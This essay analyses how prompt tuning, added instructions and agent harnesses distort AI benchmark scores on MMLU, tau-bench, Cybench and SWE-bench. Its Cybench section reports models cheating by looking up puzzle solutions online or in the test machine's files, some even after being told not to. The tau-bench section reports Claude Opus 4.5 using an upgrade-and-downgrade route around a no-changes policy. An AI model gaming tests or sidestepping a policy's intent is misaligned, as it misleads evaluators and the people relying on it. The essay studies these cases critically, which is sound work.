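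xAI's co-founder Igor Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons too. Tech Edition notes that those charts mainly compared OpenAI's models with one another. That matters less than it might seem, since unequal attempts distort a comparison between two models from one company as well. A better answer came from an independent researcher, who drew a new chart with 64-sample scores for nearly every model. Google had done the equivalent for GPT-4 on MMLU, and xAI could have done it for o3-mini-high or printed the one-attempt scores alone.

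A system that answers by a vote over 64 attempts is a legitimate product if a company sells it at a price that covers the computing. xAI later offered something similar. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 cost $30 a month and that a version with multiple agents and research tools cost $300. For buyers of the $300 version, a score based on many attempts is the relevant one.

### How much luck adds to the best of ten prompts

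Google tuned its threshold on questions separate from the test. Many people who tune a prompt try several on the test itself and keep the highest score, which raises the result even if no prompt is better than any other.

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task drawn at random from a large collection, and a tester gives it n of these tasks. Its score will differ from p by chance, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is √(0.24/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. Now suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts whose scores have independent errors. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt's score will be about 1.54 × 4.9 = 7.5 points too high. On average, the developer will report about 67.5% for a model that solves 60% of such tasks with any of the ten prompts.

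Increasing the number of tasks to 500 lowers the standard error to 2.2 points and the expected excess to 3.4, while trying 100 prompts on 100 tasks raises the excess to about 12. On a 30-problem competition test with one attempt per problem and a true rate of 80%, the best of ten scores would exceed the true rate by about 11 points on average. The same arithmetic applies to private testing of many model variants and to automated searches over scaffolds.

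In practice the ten prompts face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the test contains easy problems, all ten scores rise together, without widening the gaps between them. Two prompts that give the same result on 90 of 100 tasks can differ only on the other ten. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The 7.5 points become 5.3 at a correlation of 0.5, and 3.4 at 0.8. Shared luck still affects the final score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

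Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. In the formula from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), h² is the share of the variance among measured scores that comes from true differences, and 1 − h² is the share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate that comes from noise. For example, if noise accounts for half of the variance, it also accounts for half of the measured lead.

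The same paper considers a tuner who accepts any change that seems to help. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 2 points, and its effect is measured with a standard error of 2 points. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases it will appear to add about 1 point on average. A tuner who makes many small edits this way can see the measured score rise while the harness gets worse.

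Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent any of this, because the developer needs only the scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to leaderboards, where the top model's score probably reflects some good luck, and points out that the bias persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

Choosing a prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another removes the bias. A prompt may win on the first set through luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second, where its expected score is its true rate. In the example, the winning prompt that scored 67.5% would average 60% on fresh tasks. The final score is less precise, however, because fewer tasks remain to measure it. The method also works only if the developer accepts the result on the second set. Trying another prompt because the score was disappointing turns the reporting set into a second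 tuning set.

Luck of this kind cannot explain Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. With 14,000 questions and a score near 85%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the best of ten equally good methods would score less than half a point above its true accuracy. The threshold added five points to the plain vote. That gain would probably recur on new questions of the same type, but it came from pairing Gemini Ultra with a method that suited it unusually well. A separate split protects against luck, but not against tuning one model more extensively than its rival.

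### Does one fixed prompt treat models equally?

A shared prompt prevents unequal tuning but, like a shared scaffold, may suit some models better than others. To test this, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues at Stanford ran six models on seven benchmarks, using HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives (*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, 2025). Two of the alternatives came from automatic optimisers, programs that search for better instructions or worked examples. The optimisers used training and validation questions that were separate from the test questions.

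The clearest case is MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patients' notes. When HELM gave both models the same prompt, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. The prompt contained no instruction to reason, but o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through problems anyway. When the harness told both models to reason step by step, the 13-point gap disappeared, because Claude rose to 35.3% while o3 Mini scored 34.2%.

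Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt. Some of these changes are weakly supported. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Claude moved from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 ahead, but several of the scores had margins of error of about 3 points. The comparison also uses each model's highest test score from the five methods, which reintroduces a little of the selection bias that the separate splits had removed. o3 Mini still had the highest average score, though its lead over Claude shrank from about 6 points to 3.

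Across all models and benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with a simple request to reason, and 66.3% with the optimisers. Nearly all the improvement came from the request to reason, so a standard harness could probably achieve most of it by giving every model that instruction, without tuning for each one.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument for tuning prompts for each model. Companies tune prompts before they deploy a model, so a buyer should compare models after tuning. The team, from SAP and Stanford, optimised instructions for five models on eight datasets, five of them internal to SAP. The rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. On one set of business questions, the model that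 had ranked first came last after tuning.

The number is less dramatic than it looks, because five models make only ten pairs, several models were nearly tied, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation to see how much chance affected the result. Some of the gains came from fixing answer extraction. In one grade-school problem, a model correctly concluded that "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", but the parser took the last number, 10, as the answer. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the answer prominently at the end, though a better parser would have fixed the error for every model at once.

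One of the eight datasets also illustrates the problem of tuning on the test. It had only 56 examples. The researchers used 47 for training and 7 for validation, then computed the final score on all 56. One model gained 10 points on this dataset and rose from fourth place to first, but that result doesn't show how much it would have gained on new requests.

If much of the apparent effect of prompts comes from how answers are extracted, model rankings should vary less between prompts when grading improves. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 phrasings of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they scored four open models by the probabilities of the answer options, much as the early MMLU programs had. The average correlation between rankings under different phrasings was 0.30, but it rose to 0.92 when a second language model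 graded written answers instead. On MATH, where the ordinary parser already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either the parser or the language model as grader.

Better grading did not remove the effect everywhere. For the same four models on the harder GPQA Diamond, it raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50. Judge models are also sensitive to prompts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions never changed the ranking of four models on one dialogue test, but on another task it moved one of them between first and fourth place.

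How much the prompt matters seems to depend mostly on how close the models' scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models under differently worded prompts. The typical model's overall score moved by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best model and the worst. Some models still moved by as many as seven places, because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close together. On the American law school admission test, the leading models score 97–99% whatever the prompt, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), though scores that high leave little room for a better prompt to help. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered the MMLU score of even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, by about 2%, enough to change its rank.

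Developers also have the most reason to tune when the differences between scores are small. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The leaderboard lets contributors set their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings.

No single prompt suits every model. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), different models shared the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. It is fairer to give every model the same optimiser, budget and tuning questions, and to report the fixed-prompt score as well. But the choice of optimiser can also favour some models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compares six optimisers on eight models solving chess puzzles, and none was best for every model. A developer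 who tries all six and publishes the comparison that most favours its own model has still tuned the result, even though the published run treats every model alike.

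## τ-bench: instructions added to the system prompt

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer-service agents, and its system prompt is the company policy that the agent must follow. Anyone who adds advice to that prompt is therefore also editing the policy, which is part of the task. This makes the prompt harder to separate from the task than on MMLU, where a developer can reword the prompt without changing the question.

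### How the test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) describes 115 tasks for an online retailer and 50 for an airline. The tested model plays the agent and gets the company's policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. In one airline task, the customer wants to switch a flight to another city. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows customers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The agent should look up the reservation, refuse the change, and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

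The grader compares the final database with a single correct version and, for some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required facts such as the size of a refund. This works only if each task has only one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' scripts until they found no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model and checked the tasks it rarely solved.

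Besides the average score, τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 on retail was only about 25%. If every retail task were equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

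### What Anthropic added

Anthropic has disclosed changes to its τ-bench setup for several releases. Data Phoenix reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.2% on retail and 58.4% on airline with a "planning" tool that encouraged it to write down its thoughts. Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described text added to the retail and airline policies that also encouraged the model to write down its thoughts. Writing more takes more steps, so Anthropic raised the limit from 30 steps to 100. Most runs finished in under 30 steps and only one went past 50, so the higher limit could have changed only a few results. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* lists the same two changes.

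Anthropic's additions became more specific with τ²-bench, the test's successor, which adds a telecom support section. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added text to the airline and telecom policies telling the model to "better target its known failure modes when using the vanilla prompt" (the unmodified one). It also edited the prompt of the simulated telecom customer, who sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports similar additions.

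| Release | What the addition told the model | Other changes | Score without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Write down thoughts, using a tool | None listed here | In a separate post |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Write down thoughts | Step limit raised from 30 to 100 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Write down thoughts | Step limit raised from 30 to 100 | Not given |
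| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Avoid known failures | Simulated telecom customer | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Avoid known failures | Simulated telecom customer; corrected airline tasks | Not given |

The separate post shows why the missing scores matter. In it, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a "think" tool, which lets the model write notes between actions. On the airline tasks, the model scored 37.0% without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool without the prompt helped much less. The 20-point gain equals ten of the 50 tasks, and it persisted when the model had to succeed five times out of five, so it is unlikely to be luck. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%, a difference of about three tasks that could be partly chance.

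Outside results give only a rough idea of how much the later additions affected scores. Princeton University ran the airline tasks for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists Claude Opus 4 at 44% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% in its best run. Anthropic's figures, as recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, were 59.6% and 56.0%. Opus 4.1 thus scored lower than Opus 4 in Anthropic's harness but higher in Princeton's. However, Princeton capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens, while Anthropic allowed up to 64,000, so the differences between their results do not isolate the effect of the added text.

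Researchers at Meta did publish scores both with and without their own scaffold. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the scaffold raised GPT-4o from 68.3% to 82.6% on the retail tasks, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B from 49.6% to 81.9%, without further training. This cut GPT-4o's lead from 18.7 points to 0.7. If they had published only Llama's score with the scaffold and GPT-4o's score without it, Llama would have appeared to lead by 13.6 points. The launch table for Sonnet 4.5 may contain such mismatches, because Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own publications and from public leaderboards.

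### Would a customer write it?

A company that deploys an agent writes its own system prompt and usually tries to make it good. So one way to judge an addition to the prompt is to ask whether such a company could and would write it. The answer depends on whether the addition is general working advice, advice aimed at failures on this benchmark, or information about particular tasks.

"Write down your thoughts" is general advice that would make sense at any airline, and Anthropic recommends that customers write similar instructions with examples from their own business. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to write its own tests first and to use tools "ideally more than 100 times". Customers could copy that too, though some would not want to pay for so many tool calls. A score obtained this way shows performance that customers can get, but it cannot fairly be compared with the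 score of a rival that received no such advice.

The instruction about "known failure modes" is aimed at failures on the benchmark. Companies similarly read transcripts of bad calls and add a line to the prompt, but they use later calls to check whether the line helped. Anthropic does not say whether the failures came from the same tasks that produced the reported score. An added line such as "Check the customer's membership level before quoting a baggage fee" would help at any airline whose fees depend on membership. A line such as "When a customer mentions two trips, deal with the later one first" might help only because of how one task is written. Neither line contains an answer, and a tester could find out which one helps more generally by trying both on held-out tasks.

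Tuning on failures is especially risky when the answer key is unreliable. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent marked as failing one of these tasks may have behaved correctly, and advice that fixes the failure may teach it to repeat the key's mistake. Princeton now scores the other 26 tasks separately. The top-ranked agent on those tasks has an accuracy of 83.1%, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with 58.4% for the top-ranked agent on all 50.

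A customer could not write information about particular tasks into the prompt, because a company doesn't know what its next caller will ask or which resolution a grader expects. Princeton found such information in one of its own agents. The agent was "few-shot", meaning that its prompt contained worked examples, as the standard MMLU prompts do, but its examples file included tasks from the test. On December 8, 2025, Princeton removed all of that agent's results from the leaderboard. The problem was the source of the examples, which readers could not have learned from the label "few-shot". Scaffolds on other leaderboards have also contained answers.

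Anthropic's edit to the simulated telecom customer needs a different justification, since no company can control how its callers behave. If the caller hangs up too early, the agent may fail even though it did nothing wrong. Preventing this repairs the test, much as fixing an answer parser does, and is fair if every model talks to the repaired caller. Anthropic used the same caller for the three Claude models it compared in the Opus 4.5 card. The card's summary table also lists Opus 4.5's 98.2% on telecom beside 98.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro without specifying which caller Gemini talked to, though a 0.2-point difference means little in any case.

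τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, so even someone who adds no instructions has to choose one. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in all four. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. However, each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The team found no statistically significant differences and estimates that chance variation was about as large as the spread. One scaffold is few-shot, so leaked examples could account for part of the spread if its file has the same fault as the one Princeton removed.

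### The route that the answer key missed

In the τ²-bench airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks for solving customers' problems in ways the test's designers had not foreseen. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response in the answer key for these tasks was to refuse. But the policy also lets customers upgrade to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. Opus 4.5 worked out that a customer could pay for the upgrade, change the flight, and then downgrade again if they wished. In one run, it concluded in its written reasoning, "This would be within policy!" In other runs, it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

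Yao and colleagues tried to ensure that each task in the original test had only one solution, but they did this by running tasks many times with one model, which reveals only the solutions that model can find. In their own airline example, cancelling and rebooking is even the right answer when the ticket is less than 24 hours old.

Whether the upgrade route deserves full marks is debatable. It breaks no written rule, but Anthropic acknowledges that it produces an outcome the policy was designed to prevent, and an airline might reasonably call that a failure. A fair evaluator should decide based on the policy, preferably without knowing which models took the route. If the policy permits the route, the answer key should also accept the final database it produces, and the evaluator can rescore every model's saved runs. If the designers meant to forbid it, they should say so in the policy and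 run every model again, because the task has changed.

The evaluator must not clarify the policy for only one model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using these routes when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. In a list of prompt additions, such a sentence would look like ordinary advice about following rules. Under the original answer key, it could raise the score of the model that received it, while the other models worked from the ambiguous policy.

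Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline section, sent its fixes to the test's maintainers, and published scores for both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 | +14.9 |

The corrections turned a tie between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 into a lead of more than ten points, and erased Sonnet 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1. They fixed several kinds of fault, so the unexpected routes account for only part of the 17.7 points. (A footnote elsewhere in the card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, not 70.1%.)

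Anthropic was right to publish both columns and to advise against using the airline section to compare models. The comparison is weak because Anthropic wrote the corrections itself, its newest model gained the most from them, and no rival model was included. Anthropic did rescore a rival on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark in the same card. Its new instructions for the grading model raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 70.12% to 72.89%, equal to Opus 4.5's best score in that comparison.

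### Telling a model not to look up the answer

Some additions can lower a score and still make it more accurate. Cybench is a set of security puzzles from past competitions. In each one, the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text. People have posted solutions to many of these puzzles online, so a model with web access may find the answer without solving the puzzle.

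In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 of these puzzles under three system prompts. One had no rule against cheating. Another told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The strictest listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person resolved the disagreements that remained. Models could research general techniques, but searching for a solution to the specific puzzle counted as cheating.

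With no rule against it, nearly every model cheated at least once, and a large share of the successes involved cheating. The milder instruction reduced cheating considerably and the stricter one reduced it further, but some models still cheated. A few that had previously only searched the web began looking for the answer in the test machine's files. Total successes fell, but successes without cheating rose. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that models that would otherwise have looked up the answer worked on the puzzle instead. They ran each combination once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the results for any one model.

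Honest successes rose, so the instruction did more than remove undeserved points. But a developer that counts every success, honest or not, still has a reason to leave the instruction out, since its total would probably fall while a rival's stayed the same. Counting only honest successes removes that incentive, if someone reads the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for such checks in the system cards and technical reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four of the developers evaluate security skills, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating.

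This instruction also shows a limit of asking what a customer would write. A company that hires an agent to test its own network would have no reason to forbid it from looking up the solution, because nobody has published one. The evaluator has to add the rule because the puzzles are old and public. The rule makes the test more like the customer's situation, even though the customer's prompt would not contain it.

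An instruction works only as far as the model follows it, so Kouremetis and colleagues regard it as a first layer of protection and also recommend controls on the test environment. Cutting off the internet stops the model from searching for solutions, but it also removes the documentation that a human security tester would use. With unreleased puzzles, the model can search freely because there is no published solution to find.

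## SWE-bench: how much custom scaffolds change a coding score

Anthropic added a few lines of text to τ-bench, but on coding tests developers often replace the whole scaffold, including the tools, error handling and stopping rule. Published estimates of how much this changes one model's score range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, and two experiments in 2026 led to nearly opposite conclusions.

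### Two tests and the scaffolds that run them

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, which took problem reports from 12 Python projects and graded each repair with tests from the human programmers' fix. Some of those tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimate that about 90% of these problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the 500 problems come from the web framework Django.

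SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has longer tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, with reference solutions that average 107 lines of code across four files. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale holds back the other 858. Human experts add a list of requirements to each task to clarify what the repair must do.

On both tests, the scaffold determines how the model sees and edits the code. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks for errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and OpenCode, an open-source one, have separate tools for reading and editing files, and both summarise the conversation when it grows long. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line and never summarises. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions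 and tool descriptions sent with every model call at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Some other scaffolds make several attempts and choose one, so their scores also reflect repeated sampling.

### Where the well-known gaps come from

Two of the most cited figures, from Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, are the gaps between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified: 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. These are the largest differences in a chart that shows both models in three scaffolds, with scores from roughly 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. For more on scaffolds, the newsletter refers readers to Brand and Denain's review of the test for Epoch AI, but that review predates both models.

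In the review's own examples, GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, another scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in Agentless, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. Different organisations ran the two R1-0528 tests, which differ by almost 25 points, and Brand and Denain note that some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools at all. Chance alone would not produce gaps this large. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup.

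The rise in Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.9% to 55.4%, has weaker support. The lower figure is Scale Labs' own result, 45.89% ± 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues took the higher one from a March 2026 page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, and Morph's current page no longer lists it. A chart by Quesma (2026) also gives 55.4% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but labels it self-reported. Augment Code ran the same model in Claude Code and got 49.75%, which would shrink the gap from 9.5 points to about 4. However, Augment sells a competing agent, which scored 51.80%, so it had a reason to accept a low score for Claude Code. The scaffold probably does matter for this model, but unpublished differences in settings could account for some of the 9.5 points.

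### Three models in three purpose-built harnesses

Such comparisons mix the work of different teams. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment instead. They chose three models, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, because a public coding leaderboard placed them within a point of one another. They built three harnesses.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes raw error messages to the model and does not retry a failed tool. The improved harness summarises old steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries after certain errors. The full harness also makes the model check its work at each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table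 gives the average scores in percent and the variances Zhang and colleagues calculated from them.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.17, so their variance is (5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²)/3 = 29.56. The harness variances in the bottom row average 18.48, and the model variances in the last column average 2.37. The ratio of these averages is 7.8, the paper's headline figure. Squaring exaggerates the contrast. In standard deviations, which are in the same units as the scores, the ratio is about 2.8.

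The ratio also depends heavily on which models are in the table. If GPT-5.4 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness variance would still be 18.48, but the model variance would rise to about 79 and the ratio would fall to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability and say that 7.8 is not a universal figure. But they chose similar models and very different harnesses on purpose, and both choices raise the ratio.

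The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal harness to the full one are more reliable than the reversals in ranking. The two runs of each model and harness combination never differed by more than one point. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of harnesses and found that the models' order changed in six of nine cases. Three of those six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

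### Seven models in three products

Liu and Han (October 2026) asked whether changing the harness moves a score more than running the same harness again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, leaving most settings as the products ship, and cut off the network because agents in early runs had fetched known fixes. They also reran every model in at least one of the harnesses. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 447 others. These are the scores on the larger set, in percent, with both figures where there were two runs:

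| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

No harness was best for every model. In eight of the table's 12 comparisons between two harnesses with the same model, the 90% confidence interval for the score difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although one sends the model about twenty times as much standing text as the other.

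Total scores can hide changes on individual tasks, so Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that a model passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching to another harness also flipped 13%, and switching to another model flipped 26%. The harness seems to have changed the results about as much as chance did.

Only flipped tasks, which one harness solves and the other fails, can show which harness is better, so a small test provides little evidence. Two runs on 45 tasks have different outcomes on about six. If the same harness solves all six, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If it solves five of the six, the probability is 22%. A comparison on 45 tasks will therefore miss most real differences, while one on 445 tasks should detect a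 difference of about 5 points four times in five.

Even on the larger set, a single run can be misleading. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Two harness effects were clearly larger than this noise, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, likely because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 of 146 attempts to 99, which fits this explanation but was not statistically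 significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the difference was less than 10%.

### Why the two experiments disagree

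Applying the variance formula of Zhang and colleagues to the four models in the second table gives a harness variance of about 5.4 and a model variance of about 88. The ratio of harness variance to model variance is 0.06, compared with 7.8 in the first experiment. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models, since Liu and Han's range from a small open model to one of the strongest available. Harness variance alone is a better comparison, and it is still less than a third of the 18.48 in the first experiment. Nearly four-fifths of the 5.4 comes from Qwen3.8-27B, whose replies OpenCode cut off.

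The remaining difference is mostly in the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a weak harness, and no company would ship a product that failed in the same ways. Simplicity alone does not seem to be the problem, because mini-SWE-agent is also very simple and performed about as well as Claude Code. According to the logs, their minimal harness often lost track of relevant work or used up its 50 steps. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and one of their models averaged 141 in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Even with the full harness, Kimi K2.6 scored 60.5%, well below the 80.2% that Morph lists as the model developer's figure for the complete test. The first experiment may therefore show how much good error handling helps a model that has too few steps.

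Sample size matters less for the main results. With 100 tasks, Zhang and colleagues could detect a gain of 13 points but could not reliably rank models 2 or 3 points apart. Liu and Han's larger set is enough to rule out big differences between products, but a true difference of 3 points for one model could easily go undetected.

Both teams did reruns, so reruns do not explain the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues used the second run mainly to average the scores and check the pattern, while Liu and Han compared every harness effect with the effect of a rerun. The first experiment's harness effect easily meets Liu and Han's standard, since it was 8.5 points and paired runs differed by at most one. But those reruns agreed unusually well. In Liu and Han's reruns with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, 6–8% of tasks changed outcome. At that rate, two runs on 100 tasks would typically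 differ by about two points, and nine pairs would rarely all fall within one. If the true noise was higher than the first experiment's reruns suggest, the model rankings are even less certain, though the gain from the full harness would probably survive.

Together, the experiments suggest that a badly fitted harness can lower a model's score by 10 points or more, and that well-made products usually give similar scores on this kind of work. Neither experiment tested a scaffold tuned for SWE-bench, the kind developers have most often used to raise a published score. Zhang and colleagues changed many features at once, so it is unclear from their scores which feature helped. Liu and Han tested spreadsheet work and data analysis instead, and ran only one model twice in all three harnesses. They also found that no harness consistently scored highest.

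### When a scaffold suits one model better

The benefit of a harness change can depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. In the first experiment, moving from the improved harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points and Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5.

Some of the evidence for interactions between models and scaffolds is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding Morph's search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. But in Morph's own tests, the tool added 2.1 or 2.2 points to every model. If both models get the tool, gains that similar can reverse their order only if they were already about one task apart.

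The strongest cases have a mechanical cause. SWE-Lego, the model with extra training in one scaffold's format, scored far lower in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read its tool calls. OpenCode also cut off Qwen3.8-27B's replies. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing such faults is like repairing an answer parser, because the fault is visible in the logs and anyone can check that the fix removed it.

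Large developers also train their models with their own tools, but the advantage appears small in these tests. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in the others. A developer that insists on its own scaffold because a standard one would be unfair to its model should be able to show a larger gap than this or point to a fault in the logs.

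### Letting a program search for the scaffold

Developers can also automate the tuning. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Harness, a 2026 system in which an outer program proposes changes to the harness code and searches for versions that score better. Zhang and colleagues list its score as 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. They also cite a similar system, Agentic Harness Engineering, that raised GPT-5.4's score on that test from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model.

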